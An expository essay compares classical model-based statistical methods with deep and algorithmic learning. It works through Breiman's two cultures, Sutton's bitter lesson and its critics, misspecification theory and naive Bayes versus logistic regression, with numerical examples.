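# Modelling assumptions and the performance gap between classical and deep learning methods

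## What is the dispute about, and who holds which view?

A classical or structured method starts from an explicit model of how the data arise. A person specifies this model in advance, usually with few adjustable numbers, and uses the data only to set those numbers. Examples include hidden Markov models, which engineers used for decades to recognise speech; the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object from noisy readings; and economic theories that explain a purchase by the utility the buyer expects from it. A deep method is a neural network with many layers that learns its internal features in training instead of getting them from a designer. Engineers often train such a network end to end, from the raw input (such as a sound wave) to the final output (such as a transcript), with no hand-designed steps in between.

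Deep learning methods now predict better than classical methods on many tasks. The performance gap is the difference in test error between two methods on the same task. A common explanation for it is that classical models were elegant but brittle because they rested on false assumptions about the world, while a network with fewer assumptions could learn the structure that was actually there. This explanation is plausible and sometimes right, but it combines several claims, and the writers usually cited for it did not all make the same ones.

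### A hidden Markov model and a recurrent network

Suppose a wristband records, once a minute, whether its wearer moved, and someone wants to predict the next reading. A hidden Markov model treats the wearer as being, in each minute, in one of two states, asleep or awake, which the wristband cannot observe. Between one minute and the next the state stays put or switches, with fixed probabilities, and the current state sets the chance of a movement. Let a sleeper stay asleep with probability 0.95 and a waking person stay awake with probability 0.90; let the chance of movement be 0.1 when asleep and 0.7 when awake; and let the night begin in either state with equal probability. Those five numbers are the model's parameters, and they fix the probability of every possible night. Writing z for the hidden states and x for the readings:

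P(z₁…z_T, x₁…x_T) = P(z₁) P(x₁|z₁) × the product, over t = 2 to T, of P(z_t | z_{t−1}) P(x_t | z_t)

The formula is short because it contains three assumptions.

1. The next state depends only on the current one (the Markov assumption). How long the wearer has already slept makes no difference.
2. Each reading depends only on the state in that minute (output independence). Once we know that the wearer is awake, a movement in one minute does not make a movement in the next any likelier.
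3. The probabilities stay the same all night (stationarity).

None of these assumptions is quite true of sleepers. People sleep in cycles, fidget in bursts, and wake more readily towards morning. The model gives a sleeper the same chance of waking at two o'clock as at six, whatever values the five numbers take. Statisticians call such a model misspecified because none of its parameter settings matches the process that produced the data.

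One normally chooses the parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded data most probable. If the states were visible, one could simply count, and 280 movements in 400 waking minutes would give a waking movement probability of 0.7. Since the states are hidden, the calculation has to add up the probability of the readings over every possible sequence of states. For a movement followed by a still minute, the numbers above give 0.1695. An eight-hour night has 2⁴⁸⁰ possible sequences, but the first two assumptions allow a simple recursion to do the sum minute by minute. A standard algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the likelihood stops rising. Much of the elegance people admire in these models comes from the way the assumptions make this calculation possible.

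A recurrent network does the same task with far fewer assumptions. Its memory is a list of numbers, say a hundred. Each minute it computes a new list from the old list and the latest reading, h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + u x_t + c), and uses the new list to compute the probability of movement in the next minute. W, u, c and the output step have 10,301 parameters in total, compared with five for the previous model. Nobody decides what the hundred numbers stand for. The network can still have the same fitting criterion, which is the quantity one maximises or minimises to set the parameters. It too can be trained to make the recorded readings as probable as possible, each given all the readings before it.

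The hidden Markov model and the network both use the whole past, but the hidden Markov model summarises it as a belief about the current state. After a movement in the first minute, the probability that the wearer is awake rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the predicted chance of movement in the second minute is about 0.58. With two states, that belief is a single number, and any two histories that give the same number also give the same predictions from then on. The network summarises the past in a hundred numbers and learns its own rule for updating them.

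The hidden Markov model is therefore more assumption-laden and the recurrent network more assumption-light, where the scale measures how narrowly a method restricts, before seeing data, the patterns it can or prefers to learn. Preferences matter because many settings of the network's 10,301 parameters will fit one night equally well, and something in the design or training procedure, called the learner's inductive bias, has to favour one over another. *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (Sinz, Pitkow, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) attributes this bias to the joint effect of features such as the network's architecture and its learning rule, and holds that robust generalisation needs good biases. The no-free-lunch theorem is usually taken to show that every learner has such a bias, but *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) argues that a soft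 bias towards simplicity can help a very flexible model considerably.

A network with that many parameters could come close to memorising a night of 480 readings, so its fit to the training data is weak evidence of how well it predicts new cases. The better measure is test error, which the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, defines as the expected loss on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers estimate it by setting some data aside before fitting, or by cross-validation, which repeats this with a different part left out each time.

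### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman's dispute with his fellow statisticians centred on test error. He had left academic probability for thirteen years of full-time consulting, on problems such as predicting the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles, and when he returned he was dismayed to find that every article in the leading theoretical journal began by assuming a model for the data. He described nature as a black box that takes in variables x and produces a response y. Statisticians in what he called the data modeling culture assume a stochastic model for the inside of the box, estimate its parameters and check the fit. People in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function of x that predicts y well on unseen cases. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture. The hidden Markov model of the wristband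 would belong to the data modeling culture, and the recurrent network to the algorithmic one.

Breiman argued that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism and apply to nature only as far as the model imitates nature well. He also argued that the standard checks are bad at showing whether it does. When he added controlled amounts of nonlinearity to a simulated regression with seven input variables, the usual goodness-of-fit tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Several models can also pass the checks and contradict one another. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of thirty for a linear regression, and generally many of the resulting equations come within one per cent of the lowest error but differ on which variables matter. High accuracy on held-out data is harder to achieve by accident, so he proposed judging models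 by that, and the algorithmic ones tended to win.

One of Breiman's examples uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables recorded for each. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression, a standard data model, reduced the error only to 17.4 per cent. Breiman's own method, the random forest, reduced it to 12.3 per cent. A random forest grows many decision trees on resampled data, with some randomness in the choice of variables, and combines their votes. Its improvement over logistic regression is real, but in a sample this small it amounts to about eight patients, and Breiman ran the comparison himself.

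The journal printed the paper with comments. David Cox, the British statistician whose model for survival times Breiman had criticized, conceded that a purely empirical black box is sometimes preferable, and gave short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely cases. But he objected that much prediction concerns conditions different from those in which the data were collected. His examples were how the British epidemic of variant CJD would develop and how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Cox argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He also suspected that conclusions suffer more often from poor data and study design than from ineffective analysis.

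Bradley Efron of Stanford criticised the way methods are compared. New methods always look better than old ones, he wrote, partly because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning "the dull old standard" than the new method. He also argued that a method with more adjustable parameters than data points can succeed only through some form of biased estimation, and that if the bias is not visible, it must be "lurking somewhere inside the theory". This is close to what machine-learning researchers mean by inductive bias, and it counts against the view that only one side makes assumptions.

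Breiman conceded more in his rejoinder than his reputation suggests. He quoted Cox's passage on changed conditions and agreed with it. He also accepted that a simple data model is appropriate when the mechanism is understood well enough to determine everything in the model except its parameters. But he rejected the exclusive use of data models. He answered Efron's complaint about hype from experience, saying that he had gone to his first neural-network conference in 1992 as a grim sceptic and that the test-set results had convinced him.

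Twenty years later, Andrew Gelman (2021) replied from a Bayesian perspective in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior distribution over a model's parameters and update it using the data, and Gelman thinks Breiman misunderstood them. He writes that Bayesian inference "can be viewed as regularized prediction". In his account, the prior keeps a many-parameter model from fitting noise, just as a penalty or a vote among trees does, and nobody has to believe that the fitted model is true. His example is a model of coronavirus tests that partially pooled several calibration studies, which an earlier analysis had lumped together. Gelman and his colleague did not think the model was perfect, but used it because it let them include more information.

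In the wristband example, this means one can use the two-state model for prediction without believing that a night really consists of two states. That seems right, and it answers the charge that anyone who fits a structured model must be naive about it. But the false assumption still matters, because the model will predict the early morning badly even if the modeller never believed in stationarity. Gelman also cites a principle from his colleague Hal Stern, that the data one uses matter more than what one does with them, so a good method is one that makes it easier to include more data. If so, a flexible method may perform better because it can use inputs that the structured one cannot, which is a somewhat different explanation from false assumptions.

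*Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots* (2021), a Cambridge statistician's commentary for the same reprint of Breiman's article, argues that the boundary between the cultures has become blurry, if it still exists, and gives a case that fits neither stereotype. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most forecasters used compartmental models, which divide a population into groups such as the susceptible and the infected and describe the flows between them. The first weeks of data were not enough to estimate all the parameters, so analysts used rough guesses for some. One Oxford study set the share of people at risk of severe disease at 0.1 per cent and found it possible that half of the United Kingdom had already caught the virus by 19 March 2020. The commentary instead proposes a log-linear regression for the growth rate, a simpler classical model that does better here than the elaborate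 compartmental structure, without a neural network.

### The bitter lesson

Most people who side with deep learning today quote *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short blog post by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward). Looking back over seventy years of artificial intelligence, Sutton argues that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He writes that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding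 of the game. The same pattern occurred in Go about twenty years later.

Sutton's third example is speech recognition. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition between systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and statistical systems that used hidden Markov models and did much more computation. The statistical systems won. In Sutton's account, the hidden Markov model is the general method that beat the knowledge-based systems, and deep learning later beat it in turn. Whether a method counts as assumption-laden therefore depends on what it is compared with.

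The essay also explains the losses differently from the common explanation. It attributes them partly to false assumptions, since Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex for simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries to capture. But its main reasons are that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale, that working on it takes time away from scaling, and that researchers become attached to it. On this argument, a structured method could lose even if everything its designer built in were true.

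The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that image-labelling networks owe their success to convolution, in which the network applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. People designed this in because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and a network that had to learn it from scratch would need many times more training. Brooks argued that networks perform worse where designers leave such knowledge out. One network read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no human driver would make, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He argued that waiting for training sets large enough to teach this only moves the human work into collecting and labelling data, and that the total cost should be counted, including the electricity.

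Sutton and Brooks agree on the facts about modern vision networks, which Sutton's essay says use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". They differ on whether to stress the few built-in assumptions that remain or the many that have been removed. Brooks's point about labelling seems to me stronger, because it shows that human knowledge can enter through the data as well as through the model.

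Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued that the need for built-in assumptions depends on the amount of data. With enough data, he wrote in a reply quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2019), there is no need to impose much human bias on a model; without enough, one has to "use human-knowledge to fill the gaps". His example was self-driving cars, where computation alone cannot make up for missing data but stronger assumptions, about physics for instance, can. In the wristband case, a single night of readings is enough to estimate about five parameters at most. With nights from a hundred thousand wearers, the network keeps improving long after the two-state model has stopped.

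Some built-in assumptions are true, such as that rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and these narrow what a model can learn without making it misspecified. Chemists and physicists who train networks to predict the forces between atoms still disagree about whether to build in such facts or let a larger model learn them. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts Sutton's essay with the reply that in physics symmetries and conservation laws are "not heuristics but truths about the world".

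Sutton has since questioned whether his essay supports scaling up large language models, as many readers think it does. These networks learn to predict the next word in vast quantities of human text. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson at all. They use massive computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why one couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly, though he admitted he was speculating about why. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive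 and a negative example. Sutton therefore places human knowledge in the training text, whereas Brooks had placed it in the labels. A network can assume very little about the form of the data and still depend heavily on what people have put into them.

### Three claims that people run together

"The classical model was elegant but brittle, because its assumptions were false" combines claims about accuracy, causes and robustness, each of which needs different evidence.

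The accuracy claim is that structured models have higher test error than deep ones. This has to be measured on each task, and it does not always hold. In his comment on Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a logistic regression with 162 weights, which he called the Fat Scorecard. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and the regression slightly outperformed it on the test sample.

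The causal claim is that structured models are less accurate because their assumptions are false. Measuring the gap cannot establish this, however large the gap is. Suppose the recurrent network beats the hidden Markov model on the wristband data. The cause may be the output independence assumption, which fails if fidgeting comes in bursts. But the analyst may instead have fitted the hidden Markov model to make the readings probable and then scored it on a different task, telling sleep from waking. Or the analyst may have spent a month tuning the network and an afternoon tuning the hidden Markov model, as Efron would suspect, or given only the network the wearer's heart rate. To show that an assumption causes the gap, one has to relax that assumption, hold the rest fixed and see whether the gap closes.

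A model can predict well even when one of its assumptions is false. Classical discriminant analysis, a method for sorting cases into groups, assumes that the input variables follow a multivariate normal distribution. Hoadley applied it to hundreds of variables that took only the values zero and one, a severe violation of that assumption, and reported that it can still give an excellent predictor. This is one practitioner's testimony, without figures, but it is enough to show that proving an assumption false does not prove that it reduces accuracy.

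The brittleness claim is that structured models fail worse when conditions change. The relevant measure is error under transfer, when a model fitted in one setting is used in another without refitting. Ordinary test error does not measure this, because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The authorities mostly lean against the brittleness claim. Cox thought that understanding the process matters most when conditions change, and Breiman agreed with him. At Fair, Isaac, where Hoadley says some core products needed redeveloping every 18 to 24 months, the analysts added constraints to make the models last longer, such as forcing a score to fall as certain signs of late payment rose.

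The wristband example shows that the causal claim and the brittleness claim do not have to be true together. If every recording in the training data begins at nine in the evening, the network can learn to count the minutes and predict stillness around midnight. The hidden Markov model cannot, because it assumes stationarity. That assumption is false of these wearers and makes the model less accurate. But if nurses on the night shift wear the wristbands, the network may wrongly predict stillness around midnight, while the stationarity assumption keeps the hidden Markov model from making the same mistake.

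### Two divisions, not one

The distinction between classical and deep methods also gets confused with the distinction between methods that make many assumptions and methods that make few. Random forests are the clearest counterexample. They have no layers of learned features, so they are not deep, and they contain no model of how the data arise, so they are not classical in the sense of a structured method. Like large neural networks, they make relatively few assumptions, and Breiman counted both as algorithmic models. Some deep networks, meanwhile, have a good deal of structure built in, such as a convolutional network for images or an interatomic potential that includes the symmetries of physics.

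Two of Breiman's results show why it matters whether the dispute is about modelling assumptions or about depth. On handwritten postcode digits, a neural network that researchers had handcrafted for the data had an error rate of 5.1 per cent, against 6.2 per cent for a standard random forest. The network's depth or the handcrafting may have helped, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. On the hepatitis data, Breiman compared a random forest with logistic regression, so the result may be evidence about the effect of assumptions but not about deep learning.

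## What does a false assumption cost, in theory?

False assumptions are only one possible source of a classical model's errors. Some error is unavoidable, because even someone who knew the exact process behind the wristband data could not predict every fidget. Statisticians therefore look at excess error, the amount by which a method's error on new cases exceeds the lowest error any predictor could reach. False assumptions can raise excess error, but so can scarce data, an unsuitable fitting criterion or fitting software that stops too early.

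### Four parts of the excess error

Let R(f) be the expected error of a predictor f on new cases. Five predictors lie on the way from the best one imaginable to the one an analyst ends up with:

- f*, the best possible predictor;
- f_M, the best member of the model class, meaning the best predictor that any setting of the model's parameters can give;
- f_∞, the member that optimises the fitting criterion when data are unlimited;
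- f_n, the member that optimises the criterion on the n cases available;
- f̂, the member that the software returns.

The excess error is then the sum of four steps:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f_M) − R(f*)] + [R(f_∞) − R(f_M)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_∞)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

The terms for the predictors between the two ends cancel, so the equation holds for any method. The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the criterion mismatch, the estimation error and the computation error.

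The hidden Markov model of the wristband can have all four. The false stationarity assumption causes approximation error, and fitting the model to the readings but using it to tell sleep from waking may cause a criterion mismatch. One night contains only 480 readings, so there is also estimation error. Finally, the algorithm that maximizes the likelihood can stop at a local peak, where every small change lowers the likelihood but a quite different setting would raise it, and the resulting loss is computation error.

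In *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification*, Lee and Wang use the first three terms and call the criterion mismatch a "method-specific approximation error". In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet have no separate term for the mismatch but add the computation error, which they call optimization error. The four-part split combines the two sets of terms.

Approximation error and criterion mismatch cannot be negative, because f* is the best predictor of all and f_M is the best in its class, but estimation error and computation error can. Engineers exploit this when they stop training a neural network before it fits the noise in its data. The resulting network does worse on the training criterion than a fully trained one but predicts new cases better.

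Criterion mismatch is the least familiar of the four, and it can occur even when approximation error is zero. Lee and Wang study two groups of cases that follow normal distributions with the same spread, for which the best boundary is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more variables). A linear support vector machine, which separates the groups by the widest margin, can produce that line. But when one group is larger than the other, it puts the boundary in slightly the wrong place even with unlimited data. This adds roughly a tenth of a percentage point at most to an unavoidable error of between 5.9 and 15.9 per cent. Engineers who fit a Kalman filter by one criterion and judge it by another meet the same problem in practice.

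### Where maximum likelihood leads when the model is false

Analysts usually fit classical models by maximum likelihood, and for this criterion one can work out what happens with unlimited data. Suppose the data come from a distribution p, and the model offers a family of distributions q_θ, one for each parameter setting θ. As the number of cases grows, the average log-likelihood per case approaches its expected value, which one can write as

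Σ p(x) log q_θ(x) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q_θ(x)]

where the sums run over all possible outcomes x. The first sum on the right does not contain θ. To maximise the likelihood is therefore to minimise the last sum, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q_θ from p. It is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's probability. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

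If the model is true, some θ makes the divergence zero, and the fit converges to p. Knowing p is enough to compute the best prediction under any measure of error, such as the most likely class for classification error or the mean for squared error. The approximation error and the criterion mismatch are then both zero, whatever the measure.

If the model is false, the fit converges to the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. For example, suppose the true chance of movement in each minute is 0.2 in the first half of a night and 0.6 in the second, but the model allows only one probability for the whole night. Maximum likelihood leads to 0.4, where the divergence is 0.086 per reading, compared with 0.106 at 0.5. A forecaster who believes 0.4 predicts stillness every minute and is wrong 40 per cent of the time, while the best forecast is wrong 30 per cent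 of the time. No other single probability would do better, so the whole loss of ten points is approximation error. In other problems, the member with the smallest divergence does not have the smallest error on the task, because the divergence counts every feature of the data, including those irrelevant to the task.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) built a general theory on this reading of the likelihood. White credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first asking, independently, what the estimates converge to when the model is wrong. He showed that the estimates converge to a well-defined limit, which may or may not contain the right values for the parameters of interest. He also showed that the standard significance tests become invalid, and he supplied tests that remain valid when the model is wrong, and others that detect when it is. The statistician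 Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes the aim as convergence to "the best approximation to the truth".

The error that remains with unlimited data depends on which false assumption one makes and what one wants to estimate. Suppose waiting times at a counter follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. An analyst who wrongly assumes a normal distribution will estimate the mean by the sample average, which converges to the correct ten minutes. An analyst who wrongly assumes a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle, will estimate it by the sample median, which converges to 6.9 minutes instead. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a false likelihood to estimate means consistently. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood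 Estimation*, extended White's theory to analysts who model only the outcome given the inputs, and stressed that a wrong assumption about how the inputs arise then does no harm.

### When a false assumption is harmless

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how the same false assumption can be harmless in one case and harmful in another. To decide whether a patient has an infection, it starts with the base rate of infection and, for each feature, multiplies by how much more common that feature is among infected people than among others. This is correct if the features are independent within each group, but they seldom are, which is why people call the method naive.

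Suppose that infected and uninfected patients are equally common, and that 75% of infected patients have a fever, compared with 25% of uninfected patients. A patient with a fever then has odds of 3 to 1 of being infected, a probability of 0.75. Now suppose that the hospital's database records the fever twice, once in Celsius and once in Fahrenheit. Naive Bayes treats the records as two independent pieces of evidence and gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. The independence assumption is completely false here, and the probability is wrong, but infection is still the more likely class, so the classification doesn't change. The error matters to anyone who needs the probability itself. It raises the average log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, by about 0.09 per patient.

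If we add a rapid test that is negative for 5/6 of uninfected patients and 1/6 of infected patients, a patient with a fever and a negative test has true odds of infection of 3 to 5 and should be classified as uninfected. Naive Bayes counts the fever twice, so it calculates odds of 9 to 5 and classifies the patient as infected. The double-counted fever outweighs the test for every patient, so naive Bayes in effect classifies by fever alone and is wrong 25 per cent of the time. The best rule classifies by the test alone and is wrong 16.7 per cent of the time.

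The entire 8.3-point loss comes from criterion mismatch. Naive Bayes would give exactly the right odds for every patient if its parameters gave the Fahrenheit column the same distribution in both groups and otherwise kept their true values. The model class includes this setting, so there is no approximation error, but maximum likelihood does not select it because it makes the recorded data less probable. The loss exists only because the independence assumption is false. An analyst could remove it either by dropping the duplicate column or by keeping the same family of classifiers and choosing the parameters that best predict the diagnosis.

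The duplicated feature example comes from Domingos and Pazzani (1997), *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, which works out the general case. Suppose the duplicated feature on its own gives a probability p for class 1, and the other feature gives q. The best rule chooses class 1 when q exceeds 1 − p, while naive Bayes chooses it when q exceeds (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If p and q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two rules would disagree in about a tenth of cases. Naive Bayes can choose the right class even when its probability estimate is far off, for example when the true probability is 0.51 and the estimate is 0.99. The paper also proves that naive Bayes is optimal for conjunctions, where a case belongs to class 1 only if every one of several conditions holds, although the conditions are not independent within class 0.

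Domingos and Pazzani also show that naive Bayes makes the optimal choice in half the volume of the space of possible combinations of true and estimated probabilities, although its probabilities are exactly right only on a line in that space. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the calculation lets the true probability vary independently of the estimates, and a coin toss would also be right half the time. Their better evidence comes from comparing naive Bayes with three other learning methods on 28 public data sets. It was more accurate than C4.5, a leading decision-tree program of the time, on 19 data sets and less accurate on 9. Many of the data sets contained strong dependences between pairs of features, but the average strength of the dependence explained at most 4 per cent of the variation in how naive Bayes performed against each of the other methods. They measured dependence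 only between pairs, because larger combinations were too rare in the data to measure reliably.

Removing the worst violation of an assumption can lower accuracy. Domingos and Pazzani generated data with six features, on which naive Bayes was 92.8 per cent accurate. When they merged the two most dependent features, so that the classifier no longer treated them as independent, accuracy fell to 90.1 per cent. Merging the two least dependent features raised it to 96.9 per cent, because the classifier could then represent a pattern it had been missing. They found this pair by testing accuracy on held-out cases, and would not have found it by looking for false assumptions. In other cases the independence assumption does more harm. On a set of chess endgames, naive Bayes reached 88.0 per cent and C4.5 reached 99.2 per cent, and in a separate experiment merging a single well-chosen pair closed a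 good part of the gap.

### When a false model still wins

Even when a false assumption causes approximation error, a model that makes it may predict better than one that doesn't, because the second model has more to estimate. Suppose a bus company wants to predict how late its buses will be at each of the 50 stops on a route. Delays at each stop vary around that stop's average with a variance of 1 squared minute, and the company has n recorded delays spread evenly over the stops.

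One analyst assumes that the average delay changes in a straight line from the first stop to the last, which takes two parameters. The assumption is false, and the best straight line has a root-mean-square error of 0.3 minutes against the true averages, so its approximation error is 0.3² = 0.09. Another analyst assumes nothing about the shape and estimates each stop's average separately, which takes 50 parameters and has no approximation error.

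An average of k readings with variance 1 itself has a variance of 1/k. Each stop has n/50 readings, so the separate averages have an estimation error of 50/n. The straight line pools all n readings to estimate two numbers and has an estimation error of 2/n. More generally, each parameter that one fits by ordinary least squares adds about the noise variance divided by n. Both analysts minimise squared error and want a small squared error, so there is no criterion mismatch, and a computer can solve both problems exactly. The excess errors are

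straight line: 0.09 + 2/n

separate averages: 50/n

and they are equal when 48/n = 0.09, at about 533 recorded delays.

| Recorded delays (n) | Straight line | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.500 |
| 500 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

If the line missed the true averages by only 0.1 minutes, its approximation error would be 0.01 and the crossover would come at 4,800 delays. The closer an assumption is to the truth, the more data it takes before dropping it reduces the error.

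With the same false assumption, the line leads by 0.39 at 100 delays and trails by 0.042 at 1,000. Had the assumption been true, the line would have led by 0.48 at 100 delays, so a company that saw only a large lead could hardly tell whether the assumption was true. A lead for the flexible method is better evidence that the assumption is false, because in this example only approximation error can put the line behind. In real comparisons each method has all four terms, so the size and sign of a gap do not by themselves reveal a false assumption. A true model can fall behind because its fitting algorithm stopped at a local peak, or because the other method has an inductive bias that suits the problem and estimates its many parameters far more accurately than their number suggests.

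Comparing the methods at several sample sizes helps separate estimation error, which shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, from approximation error and criterion mismatch, which stay the same. If one plots a method's excess error against 1/n, the points should lie roughly on a straight line, and the line's intercept at 1/n = 0 is the error that more data will not remove. Lee and Wang found this straight-line pattern in simulations with as few as 50 cases. To separate approximation error from criterion mismatch, one also has to change the fitting criterion.

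Domingos and Pazzani found a crossover with a model whose assumptions were much further from the truth. They generated data from random sets of logical rules, with 16, 32 or 64 features. The rule-producing version of C4.5 suits such data and would become perfect with enough examples, while naive Bayes would still misclassify 30 to 35 per cent of cases. Yet naive Bayes was more accurate with up to about 1,000 examples, and C4.5 needed more examples to overtake it when there were more features.

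These examples take the number of cases as fixed, but the limit is often computing time. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish small-scale problems, where the number of examples is the limit and the fit can be computed as precisely as one likes, from large-scale problems, where computing time is the limit. In large-scale problems, a less precise optimiser can produce a better model. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after looking at a single random example, is the worst method in their comparison at finding the exact minimum of a criterion. But each step takes so little computation that, when examples are plentiful, it is the fastest to reach a given error on new cases. This makes one version of Sutton's argument about scaling precise, since a structured model that takes much longer to fit can process fewer examples in the same time.

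### When does structure pay?

Statisticians have studied the benefit of assumptions most closely for pairs of classifiers that draw the same kind of boundary but assume different amounts about the data. Efron (1975) compared linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression. Discriminant analysis assumes that each group follows a normal distribution with the same spread, and estimates those distributions. Logistic regression assumes only that the log-odds of belonging to a group are a weighted sum of the inputs. When the normal assumption is true, both methods converge to the best boundary, but logistic regression is typically only between one half and two thirds as efficient as discriminant analysis.

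The efficiency here is the ratio of the two excess errors in large samples. Since both shrink in proportion to 1/n, an efficiency of one half means that logistic regression needs twice as much data to do as well. Lee and Wang extended the comparison to the support vector machine and to boosting, which builds a classifier in stages and puts more weight on cases it has misclassified so far. The efficiencies relative to discriminant analysis, for groups of equal size, are:

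| Lowest possible error | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | 0.995 | 0.872 | 0.974 |
| 15.9% | 0.899 | 0.762 | 0.736 |
| 6.7% | 0.641 | 0.541 | 0.343 |
| 2.3% | 0.343 | 0.290 | 0.092 |

A true assumption saves almost no data when the groups overlap heavily, but a great deal when they are nearly separate. For example, when the lowest possible error is 2.3 per cent, boosting needs about eleven times as much data as discriminant analysis. Efficiency depends on the loss function as well as on how much a method models. A support vector machine with a squared version of its usual loss was slightly more efficient than logistic regression at every degree of overlap, although it does not model probabilities.

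Lee and Wang also simulated 100 cases with 100 variables, only one of which differed on average between the groups, and varied the correlation between variables. One method they tested was a form of discriminant analysis that assumes the variables are independent, in effect naive Bayes for normal data. When the variables were independent, its excess error was 8.5 percentage points, against 9.7 for a support vector machine. When every pair had a correlation of 0.5, its excess error was 24.5 points, against 10.3 for the support vector machine. With unlimited data, its excess error at that correlation would be only 8.0 points, because the method would then rely on the one variable whose average differs. The other 16.5 points are estimation error, almost twice what it was when the assumption held. A false assumption can therefore increase a method's estimation error as well as lead it to the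 wrong limit.

Discriminant analysis in Efron's comparison has to estimate the correlations between all the variables, which takes at least as many cases as there are variables. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, which assumes there are no such correlations. Naive Bayes is a generative method, which models how the inputs arise in each class and then derives the class. Logistic regression is discriminative, since it models only the probability of the class given the inputs. With yes-or-no features, both choose from the same family of linear classifiers, so logistic regression does at least as well with unlimited data. But Ng and Jordan showed that naive Bayes may get close to the accuracy it would have with unlimited data after a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while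 logistic regression needs a number that grows in proportion to the number of features.

The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each feature's frequency separately. The chance that a frequency estimated from m examples is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²m), and with d features and two classes there are 2d frequencies. To be 95 per cent sure that all of them are within 0.1 of the truth, that bound requires about 335 examples of each class for 10 features and about 565 for 1,000 features, so a hundred times as many features requires less than twice the data.

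Naive Bayes can still misclassify when its estimated frequencies are accurate, because it sums d terms and small errors in them can accumulate. Ng and Jordan therefore add the condition that the true total is seldom near the point where the classification flips. They show that this holds if the features are independent and most of them carry some information about the class. In experiments on 15 public data sets, naive Bayes tended to lead when there was little training data, and logistic regression tended to catch up or overtake it as the data grew. In a few cases, mostly very small data sets, logistic regression never caught up.

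Later work has tightened this result and limited its reach. Ng and Jordan's proofs concern a version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of training errors, which is hard to compute and rarely used. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) analyses the logistic loss used in practice and finds that logistic regression still needs a number of examples proportional to the number of features. Xue and Titterington (2008) objected that naive Bayes and logistic regression may not be a perfect pair, so conclusions about them need not apply to generative and discriminative methods in general. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025), which proposes a way to bridge the two approaches, points out that logistic regression also makes an assumption, namely that the log-odds have a fixed form. It also repeats the usual rule that naive Bayes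 should be expected to win only when samples are small. That rule presupposes that the independence assumption is false. When the generative model is true, as in Efron's comparison, it keeps its advantage at every sample size, though the advantage shrinks as the sample grows.

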